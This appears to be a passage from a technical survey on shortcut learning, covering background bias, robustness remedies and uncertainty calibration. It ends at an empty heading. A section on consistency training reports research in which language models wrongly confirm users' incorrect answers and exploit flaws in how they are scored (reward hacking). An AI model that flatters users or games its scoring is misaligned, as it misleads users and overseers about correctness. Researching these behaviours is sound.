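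Training on more data raised accuracy more than any change of architecture did. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 55.9%, and one trained on 940 million images scored 67.7%, although its training method also differed. The best models matched or beat people on most of the tests.

Equal accuracy does not mean that people and models use the same features, so the researchers also checked whether they made mistakes on the same pictures. Their measure was

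error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of pictures that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of pictures by chance, and the formula corrects for this chance agreement.

The extra data made almost no difference to the ResNet-50's error consistency with people, which was 0.208 with ImageNet and 0.211 with 940 million images. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, had the highest accuracy (82.9%) but an error consistency of only 0.169. CLIP had the highest consistency, 0.281, though people agreed with one another considerably more. However, on five of the 17 sets, including sketches and the cue-conflict images, more accurate models also made more human-like mistakes.

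No model matched people's preference for shape over texture. Networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image came closer than nearly all the others, even though they were trained only on ImageNet. So a stronger preference for shape doesn't require more data.

Geirhos and colleagues (2021) suggest that models make similar mistakes because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. Two different architectures trained on ImageNet had an error consistency of 0.74 on sketches, while two networks with the same architecture scored only 0.44 when one was trained on ImageNet and the other on its repainted version. The difference was in the same direction on all five picture sets compared, but it was small on silhouettes (0.71 against 0.67). These results show that training data influence which mistakes a model makes, but they do not identify any shortcut. Most of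 the 17 alterations affect the whole picture, so they cannot show whether a model relies on an animal's usual surroundings.

### Polar bears on grass

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test for that called CounterAnimal. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept 45 kinds of animal for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the "hard" group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

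Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for two model sizes and five training sets.

| Training data | Image–caption pairs | Drop, smaller model (ViT-B/16) | Drop, larger model (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| OpenAI's collection | 400 million | 16.5 | 15.1 |
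| DataComp-1B (strictly filtered) | over 1 billion | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| DFN-2B (strictly filtered) | 2 billion | 14.4 | 10.2 |

Five times as much LAION data reduced the drop by less than two points. This may overstate the improvement, because the model used to select the photographs had been trained on LAION-400M. Filtered data helped more. The larger model had a drop of 9.4 points when trained on DataComp-1B and 16.0 when trained on LAION-2B, which has more image-text pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to data quality, but they did not measure whether filtering had weakened the link between animals and backgrounds.

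Larger models had smaller drops in accuracy. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop fell from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest model. But the largest model's error rates were roughly half those of ViT-B/16 on both the easy group (12.4% compared with 26.8%) and the hard one (23.0% compared with 46.8%), so an unusual background still nearly doubled its error rate. Wang and colleagues report that larger models also had better effective robustness, a measure that adjusts for differences in overall accuracy.

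*From What to How* (2025) supports the finding on size. Larger CLIP models were better at telling pictures of a class from pictures that only contained something associated with it. Size may matter less for language shortcuts, since the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 3 kept similar shares of their performance when nouns were removed.

Models trained only on ImageNet, a far smaller collection, often had smaller drops than CLIP models. For example, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet lost 10.0 points. But Wang and colleagues chose the animals and backgrounds because a CLIP model failed on them, so the comparison is biased against CLIP. It shows that CLIP has shortcuts of its own, but not that ImageNet models have fewer overall.

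*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) made an earlier comparison using Waterbirds, a test that was not built around CLIP's mistakes. CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds fell from 88.3% on water backgrounds to 70.1% on land backgrounds. CLIP was more sensitive to the background than CLIPpy, a modified version trained on 12 million image-text pairs instead of 400 million. The models also differed in design, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

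Captions that mention the background do not seem to remove shortcuts either. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each class had a particular background colour 80% of the time. CLIP's training objective gave no real advantage over ordinary training, even when the captions named the colour.

### How much of the drop comes from the background?

The easy and hard photographs may differ in more than their backgrounds. For instance, a flamingo in flight has a different pose from one standing in water. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, therefore examined which parts of each picture led CLIP to its answer. Their method groups similar patches of the image, hides one group at a time, and measures how much worse the picture fits the chosen label.

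The CLIP model tested got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong. The background caused only 6.2% of the mistakes on the easy photographs and 7.3% of those on the hard ones, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in each group. These mistakes therefore account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most of its mistakes, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

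This probably understates the role of the background. Agarwal and colleagues analysed what supported the wrong answer, but a model may also go wrong because a helpful background is missing. If a model normally relies partly on snow to recognise polar bears, it may mistake one on grass for another kind of bear, even when it uses only the animal's features. Under their method, that mistake would not count as one caused by the background.

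Changing the background behind the same object is a more direct test. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 kinds of scene. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. It hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. Part of the average drop may come from flaws in the edited pictures, because they were compared with the original photographs rather than with edited pictures showing a typical background.

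In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) removed the background by using a segmentation model to cut out each object, then classified the cut-outs separately. This improved accuracy on CounterAnimal and four other tests with misleading backgrounds. However, one of their methods selected the cut-out that best fitted the correct label. Gains from that method show how well a model could do if it were given the right cut-out, and may exaggerate how much harm the background had done.

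## What reduces reliance on shortcuts, and at what cost?

Developers can greatly reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut if they know what it is and have labels for it, though average accuracy usually drops by a few points. Without such labels, the gains are less reliable, and much of the improvement from complicated methods comes from balancing the data and choosing good training settings. For language models, remedies tested in 2026 had mixed results, and one kind of training strengthened a shortcut.

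### When the shortcut is labelled

The simplest remedy is to balance the groups so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. One way is to discard examples until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 (4 × 56) of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. Another is to keep all the examples but sample each group equally often during training.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared two ways of balancing data on an artificial dataset with a strong shortcut, a weaker core feature and 1,200 noise features. Both led a linear classifier to use the core feature, but with one of them, drawing equally from each group, worst-group accuracy declined as training went on. This fits Puli and colleagues' argument that giving exceptions more weight makes little difference once a model fits every training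 example.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, changes the objective instead. It minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} −log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. Suppose a background rule has a loss of 0.1 on the 95% of pictures where the background matches the bird and 3 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.245, but its worst-group loss is 3. A bird rule with a loss of 0.3 on every group has a higher average loss but a lower worst-group loss, so ordinary training would select the background rule and group DRO would select the bird rule.

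This preference disappears if the network can memorise the training set, because a network with almost no loss on any example also has almost no loss on any group. On CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group when the network fitted all the data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit by stopping training early or penalising large weights much more than usual. With the strong penalty, group DRO scored 86.7% on CelebA's worst group and ordinary training scored 37.8%. The penalty did not help ordinary training on Waterbirds either, where it lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%.

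With early stopping, group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MNLI. Its average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points lower than that of ordinary training with early stopping.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer scores each label with a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks as usual, then replaced this layer with one fitted on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Only the held-out set needs group labels, and fitting the new layer takes minutes. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%.

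Retraining just the last layer can work only if the earlier layers already encode the core feature. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues tested ordinarily trained networks on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% with the original backgrounds to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. Even a network that had only seen each type of bird against its usual background rose from 38.4% to 94%. These networks could recognise the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

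However, Waterbirds is a poor test of what networks learn from biased data, because the networks had already trained on ImageNet. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, 2022) fitted a new last layer to a network that had never trained on Waterbirds, and the network reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Most of the useful features therefore came from ImageNet. Networks that started from random weights did much worse.

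Kirichenko and colleagues provide better evidence from networks they trained from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on images whose halves disagreed. With a new last layer, the networks could still classify the bottom half accurately if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. If it showed a car or truck, this worked only when the easy digit had not matched the label in at least a few training images.

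Shah and colleagues' finding that networks *use* only the simple feature therefore still holds, but it does not show that they fail to learn the other one. This is compatible with gradient starvation, which slows the weaker feature's growth without necessarily stopping it. A new last layer may be able to amplify even a small response inside the network. The failure with cars and trucks suggests that a perfect and much simpler shortcut can still keep a network from learning the core feature well.

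Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether group DRO teaches a network better features than ordinary training does. Before they retrained the last layer, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with ordinary training. Afterwards, it was 90% and 91.1% respectively. Across six datasets, no specialised method kept an advantage of more than one or two points after retraining, so these methods help mostly by changing how the last layer weights the features. The choice of network mattered more. A larger, more extensively pretrained one reached 97.2% on Waterbirds with ordinary training and a new last layer.

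Some biases are in earlier layers, so refitting the last layer only partly removes them. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on the repainted photographs from the texture experiments. The share of its decisions based on shape rather than texture rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81% when the whole network is trained on those photographs. Refitting also lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

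### Later doubts about retraining

Other researchers had reported that retraining a model's last layer on held-out data helps even when those data are as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that the features of each class shrink to a single point during training but stay spread out on held-out data. Their measurements did not support this, because the features did not seem to shrink that far in the usual training time.

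They found that retraining helped a lot when the held-out data had a more even mix of groups than the training data, but not at all when the mix was the same. Retraining is therefore a way to use balanced data with little compute, but it has little effect without such data.

Two other papers question how widely the method applies. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied it to medical data and found that it could improve performance on the worst-performing group, but the model remained susceptible to spurious correlations. *Complexity Matters* (2024) attributes the gain to lower weights on the units that carry the shortcut. It adds that core and shortcut features may share units when data are scarce or the two features are similarly complex. Reweighting shared units could not separate the two features.

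### When nobody has labelled the shortcut

If most examples fit the shortcut, a model's early mistakes are a clue to which ones don't. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use this clue in a two-stage method. They train a first model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model in which those examples count λ times:

loss = λ · (sum of losses on the first model's errors) + (sum of losses on all other examples)

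Waterbirds on land made up only 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set but 19.1% of the errors. The errors included 87.5% of this group. Replacing each error with a random example from the same group barely changed the result, so the method seems to work by roughly balancing the groups.

Part of the gain comes from balancing the classes. The shortcut gives the right answer for images of waterbirds on water, but these images were over-represented among the errors, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

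A related method, automatic feature reweighting, applies the idea to the last layer. It weights each held-out example by e^(−γp), where p is the first model's probability for the right label, and adjusts for class size. If γ is 4, an example with p = 0.01 counts about 50 times as much as one with p = 0.99. Hill and colleagues conclude that this method, too, works mainly by balancing the groups implicitly.

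Raising the learning rate takes even less work. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that it did about as well as, or better than, changing the batch size, the momentum or the penalty on weights. The paper proposes that large steps help by quickly making the network overconfident. If the network follows the shortcut with a margin of 2 on ordinary examples and −2 on exceptions, the cross-entropy loss on an exception is 17 times that on an ordinary example. Doubling the margins raises this ratio to 221, so the exceptions dominate the next updates. A higher learning rate cannot help when the training data has no exceptions, and training fails if the steps are too large.

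Uniform-margin losses and generative classifiers also need no labels for the shortcut during training.

### How much is careful tuning?

The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The last column comes from Kirichenko and colleagues and the others from Liu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
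| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

By these figures, all three remedies work well, and Just Train Twice closes most of the gap to group DRO without using group labels for the training set. But the result for ordinary training depends heavily on its settings. Idrissi and colleagues tuned every method the same way, trying 50 random combinations of settings and running each combination five times. The methods' worst-group accuracies were as follows.

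| Method | Group labels in training? | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Equal draws from each class | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Equal draws from each group | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
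| Groups cut to equal size | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Ordinary training now scores 79.7% on CelebA instead of 47.2%. Just Train Twice no longer beats it on Waterbirds, where it had led by 14 points. On CelebA, where it had led by 34 points, Just Train Twice now scores slightly lower than ordinary training, although its score varied widely between runs. Sampling equally from each class did at least as well as Just Train Twice on three of the four datasets and almost as well on the fourth.

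Group DRO's lead over simple balancing comes entirely from MNLI. On the other three datasets, cutting the groups to equal size averaged 82.2%, compared with 81.3% for group DRO, and took 5 minutes per epoch instead of 39. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that MNLI differs because negation words help with only a small proportion of its examples. Cutting the groups to equal size also discards most of MNLI's data, leaving about 9,000 of the 206,175 sentence pairs.

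All these scores also depend on group labels in the validation set, which the researchers used to choose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, every method lost between 10 and 24 points. Even group DRO, which had group labels for training, lost 15. Liu and colleagues found a similar drop for Just Train Twice, from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds. It is therefore misleading to say that such methods work without knowledge of the shortcut.

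They may not need much knowledge, though. Just Train Twice scored 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues chose its settings using only 119 labelled pictures. With half as many, it scored 76.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should also train on them, as last-layer retraining does.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. They found that choosing between models by their accuracy on the worst *class* was surprisingly effective, and it needs no group labels. They also found that the methods helped with only some kinds of shift, and that raising worst-group accuracy could worsen other important measures.

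### When the data come from several environments

Sometimes a developer has no labels for the shortcut but knows that the data come from several sources, such as hospitals. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every source. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) defines the goal as finding a representation of the input for which the same classifier is the best possible one in every source.

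Suppose the core feature is right 75% of the time at two hospitals, while a shortcut is right 90% of the time at one and 80% at the other. A classifier that uses only the core feature should give it a score of log 3 (1.1) at both hospitals, but one that uses only the shortcut should give it log 9 (2.2) at the first and log 4 (1.4) at the second. No single shortcut classifier is best at both hospitals, so invariant risk minimization (IRM) rules such classifiers out, even though using the shortcut is more accurate at each.

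Searching for such a representation exactly is difficult, so in practice developers add a penalty to the loss. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) gives the usual form:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(h) + α · (dRₑ(t·h)/dt at t = 1)² ]

Rₑ(h) is the average loss of classifier h in environment e, and t multiplies all its scores. If the derivative is not zero, making the scores slightly larger or smaller would lower the loss in that environment, so the classifier is not the best one there. The constant α sets how heavily a nonzero derivative counts.

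The invariant risk minimization penalty gives only a weak guarantee against shortcuts. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a classifier can nearly satisfy the penalty and match the ideal rule on almost all the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained classifier on data far from the training environments. The method also cannot detect a shortcut that is equally reliable in every data source, such as a chest tube that accompanies a collapsed lung at all hospitals.

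The penalty can also stop a network from learning anything. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports losses on coloured digits. A network trained in the ordinary way had a loss of 0.36 in training and 1.44 in the test, where the colours misled it. One version of IRM had a loss of 0.69 on both, the same as assigning 50% to each of the two labels. Another had 0.62 in training and 0.69 in the test, while a reference classifier reached about 0.58. This fits the DomainBed comparison, in which such methods had no advantage over ordinary training.

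Extensions of IRM try to infer unlabelled environments. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes one that uses additional information about each example, but the developer has to choose information that separates the right environments.

### When one shortcut replaces another

All these remedies act on particular groups or sources, and a model may respond by using a different shortcut. Suppose most waterbird pictures show water and also carry a photographer's signature. Balancing the backgrounds leaves the signature as predictive as before. A network that relied on water now makes more errors during training, and by the logic of gradient starvation, those errors push it to learn the next easiest feature, which may be the signature instead of the bird. Worst-group accuracy would not reveal the change, because the groups are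 split by background and not by signature.

This argument rests more on theory than on direct measurement, but McCoy and colleagues observed a similar effect when BERT learned a new rule about passive sentences from their extra examples. General-purpose remedies can also make things worse. Izmailov and colleagues found that blanking out random rectangles in the Waterbirds pictures worsened the learned features, perhaps because a rectangle is more likely to hide a whole bird than a whole background.

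Penalties meant to suppress a shortcut can also suppress useful signals when the two are entangled, according to a finding cited in the survey by Ye and colleagues. Balancing is limited in principle too, because someone has to decide which attributes to balance.

### Training language models to be consistent

Language models usually go through post-training, further training that shapes how they respond. One form, consistency training, teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts or when given the same prompt again, often using its own answers as targets. This needs no labels, and it might seem to discourage answers that depend on an irrelevant cue.

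Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first planted a shortcut by training the models on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance correlated with particular ratings, then reversed the correlation in the test. The five methods that train a model on its own selected or revised answers reduced reliance on the shortcut in half the runs and increased it in the other half.

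The other two methods pair an ordinary prompt with one that contains a misleading cue. Matching the model's answers to the two prompts lowered the error rate by 13.2 points on average, while matching its internal activations raised it by 9.5 points. With 20 runs per method, neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance variation.

In another experiment, consistency training did entrench a shortcut. Africa and Mani trained models on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always proposed the right answer, so agreeing with the user was a perfect shortcut. They then measured how often the models confirmed wrong answers proposed by users. Consistency training reduced this behaviour in only a quarter of the runs, and the method that matches activations increased it by 18.8 points on average.

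This is probably because agreement is itself consistent. A model that always agrees gives much the same answer each time, so its own answers make poor training targets. Selecting or revising those answers also seems to matter. Training models on a single unselected answer per prompt barely changed wrongful agreement (−0.7 points), but wrongful agreement rose by 7.8 points when the models first revised their answers. The same consistency methods usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and this behaviour varied far more between models.

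Consistency training raised wrongful agreement by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the versions already trained to follow instructions. The danger is therefore greatest for developers who start from a base model. All these shortcuts were planted deliberately.

### Steering a language model as it answers

Steering changes a model's computation while it answers, without retraining it. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, tried this on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that read hospital discharge notes and answered whether the patient had a given disease. They chose 16 diseases for which gender should not affect the answer, but changing one word for the patient's gender changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease.

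Two existing methods learn a correction from pairs of prompts that differ in the shortcut, then add it to the model's internal activations. On the same test notes, one method corrected only 3 more answers than it made wrong, and the other only 19 more.

Sakib and colleagues' own method does not need such pairs. It measures how strongly the model favours "yes" or "no" at each layer. If that preference grows between an early layer and the last, the method strengthens it. If a preference for "yes" does not grow, the method shifts the scores towards "no". In all other cases it makes no adjustment. The method changes the scores of the two answer words, not the model's activations.

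On these notes, the method corrected 146 more answers than it made wrong. On the full test set, it fixed 17.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point because the model's correct answers far outnumbered its errors. Asking the model to reason step by step fixed more errors (35.7%) but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong. Part of that 47.5% may be an artefact of the scoring, since the researchers counted any reply outside the permitted options as wrong.

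Steering also reduced, but did not eliminate, the effect of gender on answers where it should not have mattered. The share of answers that changed with the gender word fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes.

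## Does a classifier's uncertainty show that it relies on a shortcut?

A classifier's uncertainty sometimes shows that it relies on a shortcut, but not reliably. If a classifier became less certain whenever its shortcut stopped working, users could notice the problem even if nobody had identified the shortcut. In small experiments, however, single networks often stayed confident when the shortcut failed, and a group of networks revealed the problem only when its members disagreed.

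### Calibration

A classifier gives each label a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the label it picks. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a classifier is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

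ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total. A classifier that is always 90% confident but right 75% of the time has an ECE of 0.15.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on an i.i.d. test and still rely entirely on a shortcut. In the Waterbirds training set, 98.4% of the pictures with land backgrounds show landbirds, and 85.2% of those with water backgrounds show waterbirds. A classifier that looks only at the background and reports these two probabilities has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on new pictures with the same mix. If the new pictures instead pair birds and backgrounds at random, with equal numbers of each, the classifier still reports the same probabilities but is right only half the time, so its ECE rises to 0.42.

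### Splitting uncertainty in two

A classifier may be unsure because the input does not determine the label. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. The right additional data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is correct. Researchers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training a deep ensemble, several networks with the same architecture and training data but different random initializations, and measuring how much their predictions disagree.

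The standard calculation uses entropy, measured in bits:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability. With three equally likely labels it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If pₘ is the prediction of member m, and p̄ is the average prediction of all M members, then

total uncertainty = H(p̄)

aleatoric part = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

epistemic part = total uncertainty − aleatoric part

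The table applies these formulas to three ensembles, each with three members choosing among three labels.

| What the members predict | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is certain of a different label | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Each gives every label a probability of one third | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| All are certain of the same label | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zero uncertainty is appropriate when the picture is easy and the answer is right. But three networks that have all learned to rely on the background would also be certain of the same wrong label for a landbird on a lake. This case is dangerous because neither kind of uncertainty would reveal the error.

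Researchers differ on whether epistemic uncertainty should mean disagreement. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) illustrates the dispute with a coin whose bias is unknown. One view is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when every possible bias is equally plausible. Under the entropy formula, that state has only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The maximum, 1 bit, occurs when someone is sure that the coin always lands the same way up but does not know which way. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that both views are valid in different situations, and that shortcuts produce the second kind of uncertainty.

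### How corrupted images became the standard test

Most early work measured calibration on test data from the same distribution as the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured it as the test data moved away from that distribution. They corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They also tested classifiers on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, newsgroup posts on topics absent from the training data, and advertising data with some values replaced at random.

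They compared an ordinary network with several methods for improving its uncertainty estimates. Temperature scaling divides the network's scores for the labels by a constant T, chosen on held-out i.i.d. data, before converting them to probabilities. With two labels scoring 2 and 0, setting T to 2 lowers the confidence from 88% to 73%. Dropout averages the predictions from many runs, each with random units switched off. Variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. They also tested deep ensembles of ten networks.

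Accuracy and calibration declined for every method as image corruption grew stronger. Ensembles had the lowest calibration error under strong corruption, and five members gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling worked well on i.i.d. data and mild corruptions but fell behind ensembles and dropout on severe ones. Variational inference did best on the handwritten digits but was hard to train on larger problems, so the methods' ranking on a small dataset was a poor guide to their ranking on others.

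Ovadia and colleagues also used measures other than ECE, because a classifier can get an ECE of zero by ignoring the input and always reporting each label's overall frequency as its probability. Ensembles did best on most of these measures too. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still calls this suite "the canonical demonstration" that ensembles degrade most gracefully.

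### What later comparisons found

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested models on shifts that occur in practice, such as new camera locations and satellite images taken after the training images, instead of artificial corruptions. Ensembles of convolutional networks were again more accurate and better calibrated than single networks. But ensembling did not help when the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained transformer to classify text.

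One of those text tasks was CivilComments, where Seligmann and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration on the demographic group with the lowest accuracy. This is closer to a test for shortcuts than blurred photographs are. An ensemble did no better than a single model, and they suspect this is because the ensemble's members started from the same pretrained weights and ended up with much the same solution. They tested only one language model, DistilBERT, so the result may not apply to others.

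*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared 420 models on eight image tasks with natural shifts. Ensembling was still one of the most effective methods for calibration, and it worked best with members fine-tuned from large pretrained models. However, methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on i.i.d. data.

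In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that the networks in an ensemble disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But the difference almost disappeared when the researchers compared images on which the individual networks were equally unsure. Disagreement therefore added little information beyond a single network's uncertainty.

The ensembles had no effective robustness either, because their o.o.d. accuracy and calibration were as expected for a single model with the same i.i.d. performance. Abe and colleagues conclude that a larger single network can provide the same benefits. That may not always hold, since Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their networks and found no improvement under medium or severe corruption.

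Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three recent image classifier architectures were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Corrupting the images lowered accuracy more than confidence, which narrowed the gap between them and reduced the expected calibration error (ECE). A low ECE on corrupted images can therefore occur because a classifier's initial underconfidence offsets its failure to lower its confidence enough.

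Correcting the underconfidence can then make calibration worse on corrupted images. Among these models, temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary photographs, but raised EVA's by 0.034 under the most severe corruption. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that, on satellite images with artificial clouds, temperature scaling barely changed one model's ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403, and ensembles helped only partly.

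### Calibrated on blur, confident on the wrong background

Blur and similar corruptions leave each object on its usual background, so a background shortcut keeps working. A network that looked only at the background could therefore still be well calibrated on corrupted images.

| Test images | Background matches the label | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
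| Blurred | 95% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Clear, with most backgrounds swapped | 5% | 5% | 95% | 0.90 |

This network sometimes mistakes one background for another on blurred images, and its confidence falls in line with its accuracy, so it would get a perfect calibration score on a benchmark of corrupted images. But swapping the background does not make it less certain, because each background looks normal on its own.

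Corrupted images may even favour the shortcut, since a broad area of green or blue survives blurring that hides a bird's beak. Comparisons on natural shifts are more realistic, but they have the same weakness if the shortcut still predicts the label in the new data. To find out whether a network becomes more uncertain when its shortcut fails, an experimenter has to vary the shortcut and measure uncertainty on inputs where it is misleading or absent.

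### Lakes without birds

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this for a related task, rejecting inputs that belong to none of a system's classes. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds appeared on their usual background. They then tested the networks on land and water scenes without birds, and on images with neither birds nor those backgrounds, such as house numbers.

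They scored each image by its energy, a measure calculated from the network's raw scores for the labels:

S = log Σₖ e^(fₖ)

Here fₖ is the score for label k. A low S suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The table shows how many unfamiliar images the networks wrongly accepted when the threshold was low enough to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar images | 50% on usual background | 70% | 90% |
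|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water without birds | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Other scenes (iSUN) | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Other scenes (LSUN) | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| House numbers | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

A stronger link between bird and background made every kind of unfamiliar image harder to detect. The networks also labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds, as one would expect if they were using the background.

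The shortcut does not explain all the errors, though. When only half the birds were on their usual background, the background did not predict the label, but the networks still accepted 59.9% of the empty scenes. Much of the difficulty is probably that these scenes closely resemble the training pictures. The results also varied widely between the four runs. The standard deviation for the empty scenes was about 12 points, so their 14-point rise is uncertain. The increases for the other three sets are larger.

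Some detectors instead measure how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. At the 70% setting, one of these, the Mahalanobis score, wrongly accepted only 0.8% of the images without the shortcut but 69.4% of the empty land and water scenes. Doing better on obviously foreign images is therefore little evidence that a method will detect an unfamiliar object in a familiar setting.

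### Zeros without colour

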